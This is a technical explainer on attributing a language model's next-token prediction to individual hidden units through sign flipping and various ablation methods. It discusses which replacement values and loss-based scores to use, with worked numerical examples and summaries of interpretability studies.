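# Attributing a single next-token prediction to hidden units by sign flipping and ablation

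## What is being attributed, and to what

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The network computes these probabilities through many layers of intermediate numbers. Each place that holds one of these numbers is a hidden unit, or neuron, and the number it holds for a given text is its activation.

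Attributing a single next-token prediction to hidden units means finding which activations the prediction depended on, for one particular text and token. The direct way to do this is to run the model, change one activation, recompute everything that follows from it, and measure how much the probability of that token changes. The activation can be changed by flipping its sign or by ablating it, which means replacing it with a value (such as zero) meant to carry no information about the text.

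### From a context to a log-loss

The last step of a language model produces one number for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, read them as unnormalised log probabilities, which is a good way to think of them: only the differences between logits matter, and adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

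p(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

The log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, the one that follows in the text. It is measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a log-loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6 nats.

A toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens. Given the context "The parents", it assigns a logit of 3 to "are", the true next token, 2 to "have" and 1 to "is". The exponentials of these logits are 20.09, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 30.19, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The log-loss is −ln 0.665, or 0.408 nats.

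Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, score neurons by their influence on the token the model ranks highest. This is the true token when the model is right and a different token when it is wrong.

### What counts as a hidden unit

In a recurrent network, the older design, a hidden unit is one coordinate of the hidden state. This state is a vector that the network carries from each step to the next as it reads a text one token or character at a time. Each layer computes its new state from its own previous state and from the layer below, and the logits are weighted sums of the top layer's state. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the variant at the centre of Karpathy and colleagues' analysis, keeps two vectors per layer, a memory cell c and a hidden state h. They are related by h = o · tanh(c), where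 o is a gate between 0 and 1. An experimenter therefore has to say which of the two to change. Reversing the sign of either has the same effect on the very next prediction, because tanh(−c) = −tanh(c) and c affects that prediction only through h. The choice matters for later tokens, because c also passes directly into the next step's memory.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, has no such state. It runs every position of the text through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The residual stream connects the blocks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a running sum that starts as the token's embedding and to which every attention part and MLP adds its output. The model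 computes the logits from this sum after the last block.

The MLP first expands the vector from the residual stream into a longer one. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that much of this research uses, this longer vector has 14,336 coordinates in each of 32 layers. The MLP then applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate. Llama's MLP is gated, so it also multiplies each result by a second number computed from the same input, and the resulting activation can be positive or negative. Finally, a matrix called the down-projection compresses the long vector to the width of the residual stream. The hidden units are the coordinates of the long vector just before the down-projection.

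Their role in the sum is simple. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, put it, each neuron adds to the residual stream its activation times one fixed vector, its own column of the down-projection:

MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … (plus a constant, in models that have one)

The vectors w are the same for every text and only the activations a vary, so changing one activation changes how much of one known vector goes into the stream. Every later layer takes the altered stream as input and may change its output as a result. The measured effect includes any such changes as well as the vector's direct effect on the logits.

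A unit also has a separate activation at every position in the text. Arora and colleagues therefore treat the same unit at two positions as two different things, and any attribution should do the same. Shilov and colleagues change activations only at the last position. They point out that this misses earlier steps in the computation. In "2+5=", for example, some neurons might read the operands at earlier positions before others do the addition at the end.

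The prediction is attributed to the hidden units, rather than to the coordinates of the MLP's output a step later, because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately. Suppose the nonlinearity keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Applied to the pair (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, to (1.41, 0), then passed through the same function and rotated back, the result is (1, −1). Applying the nonlinearity along different axes would therefore give a different network. The output's axes are arbitrary to the extent that one could rotate the whole residual stream, correct every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and have a model with different coordinates that makes exactly the same predictions.

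Arora and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis to explain a difference they measured. Accounting for subject–verb agreement ("The parents … are") in Llama 3.1 8B took about a hundred times fewer units when they used MLP activations than when they used MLP outputs. They also compared activations with learned features, which come from a second network trained to re-express the model's activity in more readable pieces. These features reproduce the activity imperfectly and leave an error term that nobody can interpret. Hidden units leave no such error because they are part of the model itself.

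### The effect of a unit

The effect of a unit on one prediction is the log-loss after the intervention minus the log-loss before it. In the earlier example, "The parents", suppose setting unit A to zero lowers the logit of "are" from 3 to 2, and setting unit B to zero lowers the logit of "have" from 2 to 1.

| | Logits (are, have, is) | Probability of "are" | Log-loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
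| No intervention | 3, 2, 1 | 0.665 | 0.408 | – |
| Unit A set to zero | 2, 2, 1 | 0.422 | 0.862 | +0.454 |
| Unit B set to zero | 3, 1, 1 | 0.787 | 0.240 | −0.168 |

A positive effect means that the loss rose when the activation changed, so the original activation was making the true token more likely. A negative effect means that it was making the true token less likely. A unit can do this without changing the true token's own logit, as unit B does by raising a competitor's. The size of an effect gives a ratio of probabilities, so +0.454 nats means that the intervention divided the probability of "are" by exp(0.454), or about 1.58.

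### Where the method comes from

Karpathy and colleagues trained character-level networks on *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux kernel, then coloured the text according to the value of one memory cell at a time. Some cells were easy to interpret. One started each line at a high value and decayed with every character until the line ended. Another was active inside quotation marks and kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although training had passed error signals back over only 100. They only observed the cells and did not alter the quotation cell to see whether the network would stop predicting the closing mark. They did, however, criticize earlier ablation studies for looking only at a network's overall score on a test set.

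The subtraction itself is close to one in Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They set one coordinate of a word vector, or one hidden unit, to zero and recorded the change in minus the log-probability of the correct label. Their networks were classifiers, for tasks such as naming a word's part of speech, and did not predict next tokens. Their score also differs from the effect above in two ways. It is an average over many examples, and it divides the change by the original loss. The division matters more than it may seem to. A rise from 0.01 to 0.05 nats scores 4, while a rise from 2 to 2.5 scores only 0.25, so predictions that were nearly certain to begin with can dominate the average. (The formula as printed gives helpful units a negative score. The paper's text and tables use the opposite sign, with negative meaning that erasure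 improved the prediction.)

In Li and colleagues' classifiers built on GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, coordinate 31 dominated almost every task. When they deleted it and retrained, coordinate 26 became dominant instead, and deleting both before retraining did not lower accuracy. So a coordinate's large effect in one trained network does not show that the task requires that coordinate.

Most interpretability work later turned from single neurons to learned features, because one neuron often fires on several apparently unrelated kinds of input. Interest in neurons began to return in November 2025, when researchers at Transluce, which produced Arora and colleagues' paper, showed that small sets of neurons can account for what a model does on a task. It grew in October 2026 with Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which estimates, as a working hypothesis, that roughly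 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes this claim. It tested 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons on each token, though a smaller share of their total. Across the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse with this one

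People who ask why a model predicted a word often want to know which words in the context were responsible. Li and colleagues also studied this, using the same score but erasing input words instead of coordinates. In the film-review snippet "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", removing "bonehead" made their classifier better at recognising praise. Such a result identifies the word that caused the problem but not the hidden units that carried its influence to the output, and a list of units would not show which words had activated them.

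Explaining a unit's effect on one prediction also differs from describing what the unit usually responds to. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the prediction for two unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John, so someone who relied on it to explain either prediction would overlook the neuron.

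A third kind of result, an average over a corpus, may not hold for a single prediction. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many parallel MLPs. On every pass they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those MLPs, and the loss rose by 2.9%. That average rise could come from no damage on most tokens and severe damage on a few. Neurons that matter for most predictions of a kind can also hardly matter for a particular one. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing them upsets most predictions of that kind, but hardly matters in a stock phrase such as "to give you an", where "example" follows anyway.

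### Faithful, necessary, sufficient

An attribution is a claim that certain units produced a certain prediction. The claim is faithful if the model behaves as the claim implies when we remove those units or keep only them. Faithfulness doesn't depend on how sensible the units look to a human reader.

A set of units is necessary if removing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction survives when all the other tested units are removed. Sufficiency is relative to the tested units because attention and the untested layers normally keep running. Arora and colleagues use "faithfulness" more narrowly, for something close to sufficiency, and use "completeness" for the test that removes the chosen units.

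The six "an" neurons meet both conditions on most of the prompts that Shilov and colleagues sampled. The model gave its top token an average probability of 0.57 on these prompts, and removing the six shifted that probability by 0.42 on average. Switching off the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same six layers, except for four that are important on a large share of all prompts, shifted it by only 0.08. With those neurons off, removing any one of the six made almost no difference, so the six are necessary only as a group.

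## Choosing what to put in the unit's place: sign flip, zero, mean or another input's value

To measure a unit's effect, the experimenter replaces its activation with another number. In the examples so far that number was zero, but it could also be the negated activation, the unit's average activation, or its activation on a different text. A unit can have a large effect under one of these choices and almost none under another, because each changes the activation in a different way.

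### The choices and their questions

| Intervention | The activation a becomes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flip | −a | What if the unit pushed equally hard in the opposite direction? |
| Zero ablation | 0 | What if it contributed nothing? |
| Mean ablation | μ, its average over a set of texts | What if it contributed its usual amount? |
| Resampling | its value on another text, drawn at random | What if it contributed what it does elsewhere? |
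| Counterfactual replacement | its value on a minimally edited version of this text | What if it responded as though one detail were different? |
| Reflection about the mean | 2μ − a | What if it departed from its usual amount equally far on the other side? |

Suppose a unit's activation is 3 and its average is 2.8. Zero ablation changes the activation by 3, a sign flip by 6, and mean ablation by only 0.2. Reflection about the mean turns 3 into 2.6, a change of 0.4. This reflection is the counterpart of a sign flip for units that are not centred on zero, since it reverses the part of the activation that varies between texts and keeps the average. For a unit that averages zero, the flip and the reflection are the same.

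*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls a method "total ablation" if the value it writes in is statistically independent of the input. Zero, the mean and a randomly resampled value all meet this condition. A sign flip does not, because the original activation a can be recovered from −a. Flipping therefore keeps all of the unit's information but reverses how the network uses it. Counterfactual replacement also fails the condition, because the edited text shares most of its words with the original.

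Li and colleagues used zero ablation as early as 2016, under the name "erasure". Li and Janson list earlier methods that use zero, mean, resampled, noisy and counterfactual values, but they don't list sign flipping. No paper appears to have established single-unit sign flipping as a standard method for language models, so anyone who uses it has to justify it case by case.

### How a flip relates to zero

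Let L(r) be the log-loss when the experimenter writes the value r in the unit's place and lets the rest of the model recompute. Let g be the slope of L at the actual activation a, and H its curvature there (the second derivative). For values of r near a,

L(r) − L(a) ≈ (r − a)g + (r − a)²H/2

Putting in r = 0 and r = −a gives the two effects:

zero effect ≈ −ag + a²H/2

flip effect ≈ −2ag + 2a²H

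flip effect ≈ 2 × zero effect + a²H

If the curvature is negligible, flipping a unit's sign has twice the effect of zero ablation, so both methods rank the units in the same order. Flipping then adds no information, though its larger effects are easier to distinguish from rounding error.

The curvature is often not negligible, but its sign is known when the unit affects the logits only by its own direct addition to the residual stream, with the later layers and the final rescaling held fixed. Each logit is then a straight-line function of r, and log-loss is a convex function of the logits, so L is convex in r. A convex function's value at a midpoint is never more than the average of its values at the two ends, and zero is the midpoint between a and −a. The flip effect is therefore at least twice the zero effect. This bound may no longer hold once later layers respond to the change.

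A toy model with two possible tokens and three units shows the size of the difference. Each unit adds a fixed amount to the true token's log-odds (its logit minus the other token's logit). The contributions are 1.5, 1.0 and −0.5, so the log-odds are 2.0, the true token's probability is 0.88, and the log-loss is ln(1 + e⁻²), or 0.127 nats.

| Unit | Contribution | Log-odds after zeroing | Zero effect | Log-odds after flipping | Flip effect |
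|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | 0.5 | +0.347 | −1.0 | +1.186 |
| 2 | +1.0 | 1.0 | +0.186 | 0.0 | +0.566 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.048 | 3.0 | −0.078 |

Both interventions rank the units in the same order, but the flip effect is 3.4 times the zero effect for unit 1 and only 1.6 times for unit 3. The loss rises steeply as the true token becomes unlikely and flattens as it becomes nearly certain, so flipping exaggerates the effects of the helpful units relative to that of the harmful one. The formulas above are also more accurate for small changes than for large ones. For unit 3, they predict −0.046 for zeroing and −0.067 for flipping, both close to the true values. For unit 1, they predict 0.297 for zeroing and 0.830 for flipping, but the true flip effect is 1.186.

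With more than two tokens, different interventions can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a unit helps. In the earlier example, "The parents", the logits of "are", "have" and "is" were 3, 2 and 1. Suppose one unit adds 1 to the logit of "have" and subtracts 0.8 from that of "is". Zeroing the unit gives logits of 3, 1 and 1.8, and the loss falls by 0.045 nats, so the unit looks harmful. Flipping it gives 3, 0 and 2.6, and the loss rises by 0.135 nats, so the unit looks helpful. Both results are correct, since the model would have done slightly better without the unit but worse with its opposite, which raises "is" enough to compete with the correct token, "are".

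The first-order effect of mean ablation is −(a − μ)g, which depends on how far the activation is from its average, whereas the effects of zeroing and flipping depend on the activation's full size. If a unit's activation is 3 on every text, zeroing or flipping it can have a large effect, but mean ablation has no effect. The choice between zero and the mean therefore usually matters more than the choice between zero and a flip.

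Averaged over many draws, resampling has the same first-order effect on the loss as using the mean. The curvature H adds a further σ²H/2, where σ² is the variance of the activation across texts. So where the loss curves upwards, random values from other texts should give a higher loss on average than the mean does, even though both remove the same information.

### When a flipped activation is a possible one

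A model's later layers learned to work with the activations that occurred in training. If the unit never takes the value −a, a large flip effect may only show that the later layers handle an unfamiliar input badly. Whether −a can occur depends mainly on the function that produces the activation.

Flipping is most natural in older recurrent networks. Their units usually pass through tanh, whose range from −1 to 1 is symmetric, so negating any possible value gives a value that is also possible. In the extreme case, the units are saturated and stay at the ends of that range. *Theory of Saturated Neural Networks* treats each neuron of such a network as having just two possible values, −1 and 1. Flipping is then the only change that gives the unit a possible value, and zero never occurs. Even so, flipping a single unit can put the network in an unfamiliar state, because a network with k such units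 has up to 2^k joint states and may never otherwise reach that one.

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so flipping an active ReLU unit from 3 to −3 gives it a value it can never produce, while zero is its normal inactive value. When a ReLU unit is inactive, its activation is already zero, so neither flipping nor zeroing changes anything. If the prediction depended on that unit staying inactive, only a mean, resampled or counterfactual value could reveal it.

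GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, can output negative values, but none below about −0.17. Flipping an activation of 3 gives −3, which is far outside this range. Flipping −0.1 gives 0.1, an ordinary value.

The gated units in Llama and most other current open models are more favourable to flipping. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the activation as a product:

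a = Swish(x_gate) · x_in

Swish, also called SiLU, is another smooth version of ReLU. x_gate and x_in measure how strongly two directions are present in the normalised residual stream. When x_gate is large and positive, the activation is strongly positive or negative depending on the sign of x_in, so the same neuron can add its output vector to the stream on one text and subtract it on another. Flipping the activation's sign gives exactly the activation the neuron would have had if x_in had the opposite sign and x_gate were unchanged.

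In one of Gerstner and Schütze's illustrations, the gate detects that a verb should come next, while x_in and the output vector both represent the word "review". If a verb is due, this neuron strengthens the stream's existing leaning for or against "review". Flipping the neuron's sign makes it weaken that leaning instead. Gerstner and Schütze have a separate class for neurons that normally do this, so the flip produces a kind of behaviour that already occurs in these models.

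Not every gated neuron can take both signs. If a neuron's two input directions coincide, x_gate and x_in always have the same sign, so their product is never negative. Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose two directions are roughly perpendicular, so x_in can take either sign. The safest course is to record the unit's activation over a few thousand tokens and see whether −a falls within the observed range.

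Flipping also has an advantage over zeroing that has nothing to do with range. Before each attention part and MLP, the model rescales the residual stream according to its overall size, so an intervention that changes this size alters the scale of everything else in the stream as well. If s is the stream without the unit's contribution and w is the unit's output vector, the squared length of the stream is

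|s + aw|² = |s|² + 2a(s·w) + a²|w|²

Zeroing the unit removes the last two terms. Flipping it reverses only the sign of the middle term, which is small when w is nearly perpendicular to the rest of the stream.

### Flipping thousands of units at once

*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that signs matter. Kong and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, three models with SiLU gates. SiLU's output never goes below about −0.28, and analysts have often ignored its negative part as too small to matter. The study focused on "Wasserstein neurons", whose gate inputs, measured across texts, are distributed very differently from a bell curve. These neurons tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs.

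One experiment flipped the sign of the gate's output only at positions where it was negative. Because the gate's output is one factor of the activation, this also flipped the activation's sign at those positions.

Flipping the sign of the negative outputs of the top 2% of neurons in each layer raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2277. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log-loss, so the average loss rose by about 5.9 nats per token. Zeroing the negative outputs of 2% of neurons only doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, a rise of about 0.7 nats, and Qwen needed 5% to double. To first order, flipping should raise the loss twice as much as zeroing, but here it raised it at least eight times as much. Flipping also raised the loss more than zeroing the selected neurons' positive outputs did. Because flipping preserves magnitudes, a change in the scale of the residual stream is unlikely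 to explain the increase.

As a control, they applied the same flip to equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons in each layer. They show the result only as a curve, but they give figures for the corresponding control with zeroing. On a test of grammatical agreement and related rules, zeroing the negative gate inputs of the top 1% of neurons lowered Llama's accuracy from 84.4% to 55.2%, while doing the same to a random 1% lowered it only to 84.1%. So the damage depends on which neurons are chosen, at least for zeroing.

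Kong and colleagues' results are a good reason not to ignore small negative activations, but they don't settle whether flipping is a good way to study one unit's effect on one prediction. Nor are they evidence that flipping units one by one gives a better ranking than zeroing them. The experiment changed 2% of Llama's hidden units, about 9,000, at every position and in every layer, so each layer received the distorted output of the layers before it. When Kong and colleagues intervened on a few layers at a time, they found that small amounts of damage accumulate with depth. Flipping one activation from −0.2 to 0.2 might barely change the loss, and an average over a corpus would not show on which tokens the flip mattered.

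### A large effect from a nearly constant activation

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives the clearest example of how zero ablation can lead to a wrong conclusion. In the first of two studies, Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered ten questions about capital cities. Each prompt contained three worked examples, followed by a question with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". The score was the margin, which is the correct letter's logit minus the other letter's.

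Yavuz looked for important neurons in layers 14 and 21, changing activations only at the last position of the prompt. He estimated every neuron's effect from its gradient, then measured each effect by zeroing the neuron. For each question, he took the six neurons with the largest measured effects and added the next six by estimated effect. Zeroing all twelve lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers did not change it.

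The effect of zeroing any subset of the group was almost exactly the sum of its members' separate effects. Rephrasing the questions hardly changed the ranking of the subsets. Neuron 692 in layer 14 was the strongest for all ten questions, and swapping the two options didn't change that. On ten new questions, zeroing the group chosen using the first ten still lowered the margin by 24%, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 1% or less.

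Yavuz then replaced the twelve activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin stayed within about 1% of its original value. This held whether the other question had the same correct letter or a different one, and using the average over other questions gave the same result. The margin barely changed because the activations hardly varied between questions. A typical one had a magnitude of 2.53 and was only 0.12 away from its own average on the other questions. The earlier result is therefore not enough to conclude that these neurons help the model to recall capitals.

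The first-order formulas predict this outcome. Mean ablation typically moves these activations about a twentieth as far as zero ablation does, so it should lower the margin by roughly 1% where zeroing lowers it by 27%. Sign flipping would have made the problem worse, since it moves a typical activation by about 5 and should roughly double the drop from zeroing. Reflecting the activation about its mean would have moved it by 0.24.

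Zeroing those neurons still changed the model's margin, because the margin depended on them producing roughly their usual output. Anyone who wants to delete them needs to know that. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that they carried information about Paris.

The resampling result is also limited, because all the questions had the same format. If the neurons carried the information that the answer should be a letter, for example, every replacement value would have carried it too. An average over ordinary prose might have produced a large effect again. Mean ablation and resampling leave in place whatever the replacement texts have in common with the text under study, so the result depends on which texts are chosen. Those texts should not include the one under study. In his first pilot, Yavuz averaged over a set that included the question under test, and he then replaced that set with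 a separate one.

Neurons that zeroing picks out do not always have nearly constant activations. In the second study, replacing their activations with values from other questions disrupted the answers to two-step questions.

### Damage that comes from the replacement value

Li and Janson explain why zeroing can have such large effects by distinguishing two ways a replacement value does harm. In deletion, the model loses information it needed. In spoofing, the new value supplies false information, or information that conflicts with the rest of the model's activity in a way that never happened in training. Suppose a unit is at 2 when the subject of a sentence is plural and at −2 when it is singular. Setting the unit to zero deletes this information. Setting it to −2 for a plural subject also gives later layers the false information that the subject is singular. A measure of how much the prediction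 depended on the information should count only the deletion.

Their solution, optimal ablation, is to use whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the value r that minimises the average loss over a set of texts when r replaces the activation on all of them

The loss here measures how far the predictions move from the original model's, not from the true tokens. No replacement value chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, a*. This holds even for random replacements, because they are mixtures of constants, and each constant does at least as much damage as a*. Any damage beyond that of a* must therefore come from spoofing. There is no formula for a*, so the search starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent.

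Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as using the mean. By this argument, nearly nine tenths of a typical zero effect came from the value zero and not from lost information. They also ranked the components by counterfactual replacement, changing the names in the prompt. The correlation with this ranking was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. Li and Janson point out that counterfactual replacement removes less information than optimal ablation but does more damage, which suggests that it also involves some spoofing.

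These components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Zeroing one is much more disruptive than zeroing one hidden unit, so the proportions may not hold for single units.

Optimal ablation is also poorly suited to single predictions. If the constant is fitted only on the text under study, the best value is the unit's existing activation, and the damage is zero for every unit. The experimenter therefore has to fit the constant over many texts, and it may then not be the least harmful value for the one under study. Fitting it separately for each of Llama's roughly 459,000 hidden units would also take a lot of compute.

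Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed peak ablation, an alternative that takes less computation. They sort a neuron's activations across a dataset into narrow bins and replace the activation with the midpoint of the bin that holds the most values. The idea is that a neuron has a default value, usually near zero, and moves away from it when it detects something. The method differs from mean ablation for neurons whose distribution is lopsided or has two peaks. If a neuron is usually close to either 2 or −2, the mean is near zero, a value the neuron rarely takes.

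They ablated increasing numbers of randomly chosen neurons inside attention heads. With half of them ablated in Mistral 7B, the loss rose from 1.89 to 2.35 using the peak, 2.43 using the mean and 2.49 using zero. Resampling values from random or machine-generated text gave losses between 4.5 and 5.9. In a vision model, the three constants were indistinguishable. The small gaps between the constants make sense because most of these neurons are centred on zero, but hidden units in an MLP may be different. The high losses from resampling fit the curvature argument above, but this was also a severe version of the method, because the replacement texts had nothing in common with the originals.

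### Values that point to a different answer

Counterfactual replacement deliberately gives the model misleading information. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared it with mean and zero replacement in Qwen2.5-32B. Their 46 tasks, from four domains, used pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as "The keys on the table", which requires "are", and "The key on the table", which requires "is". For each task, they found the most important 0.1% of neurons, then replaced those neurons' activations while the model did a different task from the same domain. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

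| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Counterfactual values did between two and eight times as much damage as the other two. Han and colleagues expected this, because such values push the model towards the wrong answer as well as removing support for the right one. The way they selected neurons may also have contributed. Their score multiplies a gradient by the difference between the activations on the two prompts, so it favours neurons for which counterfactual replacement makes a large change.

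Neither zero nor the mean was consistently more damaging. With all three methods, replacing a task's neurons hurt tasks in the same domain more than tasks in other domains, which was the paper's main claim. So a broad comparison between groups of neurons can still hold when a different reference value changes the size of the effect. Given Yavuz's result, the same may not be true of a claim that particular neurons carry particular information.

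### Matching the value to the question

Zero is the right choice to test whether the prediction needs the unit's output at all, including any part that is the same on every text. This is the relevant test for someone who plans to delete the unit. Zero is also convenient when no comparison text is available. Arora and colleagues measured attribution scores relative to the counterfactual activation when they had paired sentences and relative to zero when they did not.

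The mean or a set of resampled values is better for testing whether the unit carried something specific to this text, which is the question people more often have in mind. The comparison texts that supply these values should share whatever the experimenter wants to hold constant, such as the prompt format. A single resampled value can be unusual by chance, so resampling requires several draws, and their spread is worth reporting along with their average. If the unit's distribution has two peaks, the mean can fall between them, at a value the unit rarely takes. Resampling or using the value at one of the peaks avoids this problem.

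Counterfactual replacement suits a question about one distinction, such as whether a unit helped the model choose "are" over "is" because the subject was plural. It needs a second text that differs only in that respect and, in practice, has the same number of tokens, so that the positions line up. Han and colleagues dropped every pair that failed this condition. The measured effect should be read as the effect of giving the model wrong information, which is usually larger than the effect of giving it none.

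A sign flip measures how much better or worse the prediction would be if the unit's contribution were reversed. It makes sense for tanh units and for gated units that take both signs, though reflecting the value about its mean is better when the unit's usual value is far from zero. For an active ReLU unit or a strongly active GELU unit, the effect of a flip is hard to interpret, and setting the unit to zero is preferable.

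If there is time for only two interventions, zero and the mean are the most informative pair. To first order, zeroing the unit has effect −ag and mean ablation has effect −(a − μ)g. The difference, −μg, is due to the unit's usual level. If zeroing a unit lowers the token's log-probability by 0.30 nats and mean ablation lowers it by 0.01, almost all of the zeroing effect comes from the unit's usual output on the comparison texts.

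## Choosing the score: what a change in log-loss measures and what it hides

Changing one activation can change the logit of every token in the vocabulary, and the experimenter has to reduce all those changes to one number. The effect defined earlier uses the change in the true token's log-loss. This score misses some changes entirely, and when a prediction is almost certain, it can be close to zero even for a unit that contributed a lot.

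### The two parts of a change in log-loss

Let z be the true token's logit and Z the softmax denominator, the sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary. The log-loss is then ln Z − z. With z′ and Z′ for the values after the intervention,

effect = (z − z′) + (ln Z′ − ln Z)

The term z − z′ is the fall in the true token's logit. The term ln Z′ − ln Z is the change in the log of the denominator. The denominator grows when the candidates' logits, including the true token's, rise overall.

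In the earlier example, "The parents", setting unit A to zero lowers the logit of "are" from 3 to 2, so z − z′ is 1. But "are" also supplied most of the denominator, so the denominator shrinks from 30.19 to 17.50 and its log falls by 0.546. The effect is the difference, 0.454 nats. Unit B doesn't change the logit of "are" and acts only through the denominator.

If every logit falls by 1, every exponential shrinks by a factor of e, so ln Z also falls by 1. The loss does not change because it is ln Z minus the target logit, and both fall by the same amount.

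The opposite case starts from logits of (2, 0, 0), with the true token first, which gives the true token a probability of 0.787 and a loss of 0.240. Suppose intervening on a unit raises one rival's logit from 0 to 2. The true token's logit is still 2, but Z rises from 9.39 to 15.78 and the loss rises to 0.759. The unit had been lowering the loss by 0.519 nats only by keeping the rival's logit low.

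For small changes, ln Z moves by the average of the logit changes, weighted by probability. If δ is the change in a token's logit and p its original probability,

effect ≈ (sum of p · δ over the vocabulary) − δ of the true token

A rival with a probability of 0.2 therefore counts a thousand times as much as one with a probability of 0.0002.

### Four other scores

Researchers also use the raw logit of the true token, its probability, its margin over one named alternative, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence compares the whole distribution before the intervention, p, with the one after it, p′:

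KL = sum of p · ln(p / p′) over the vocabulary

The table applies five changes to the logits (2, 0, 0). The second token is the named alternative.

| Change | New logits | Fall in logit | Fall in probability | Fall in margin | KL | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All logits fall by 1 | 1, −1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Named alternative rises | 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.319 | 2 | 0.306 | +0.519 |
| Other rival rises | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 0.319 | 0 | 0.306 | +0.519 |
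| Rivals trade probability | 2, 0.64, −2.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.177 | 0 |
| True token rises | 4, 0, 0 | −2 | −0.178 | −2 | 0.222 | −0.204 |

The raw logit is the easiest score to trace back to a unit, because the unit's output vector adds to it directly. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, uses it alongside probability, partly because it reveals components that lower an answer's logit even when the answer's probability is near zero with or without them. But the raw logit also changes when every token's logit shifts by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it misses a unit that affects the prediction only by changing other tokens' logits.

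Subtracting an average fixes the first fault. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) subtract from each contribution its average over the vocabulary. This average barely reflects changes to individual rival tokens, since raising one rival's logit by 2 in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens moves it by only 0.00004. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) instead subtracts the mean logit of the four answer options from the correct answer's logit, so a component that lowers the wrong options' logits also raises the score.

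Probability does depend on the rival tokens, but its sensitivity varies with its starting value. If a token has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). A small change in the log-odds changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, a factor of 0.25 at even odds and almost zero when p is near 0 or 1. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives practical advice on choosing among these scores. Its summary on the forum LessWrong warns that probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and shrinks them elsewhere.

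Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, report a case where this matters. They gave GPT-2 small the kind of sentence that Li and Janson used, in which the right continuation is one of two names. They then swapped a name so that the answer changed, and restored the original output of one attention head at a time. Earlier work had found two heads that make the correct name less likely. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of them when they measured probability, but both when they used the margin or KL divergence. This is probably because the correct name was already improbable on the altered prompt, so its probability had little room to fall. The metrics differed on only one head in a small model, and the difference disappeared when they corrupted the prompt with random noise instead. They still recommend the margin, partly because it can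 detect components that hurt the answer.

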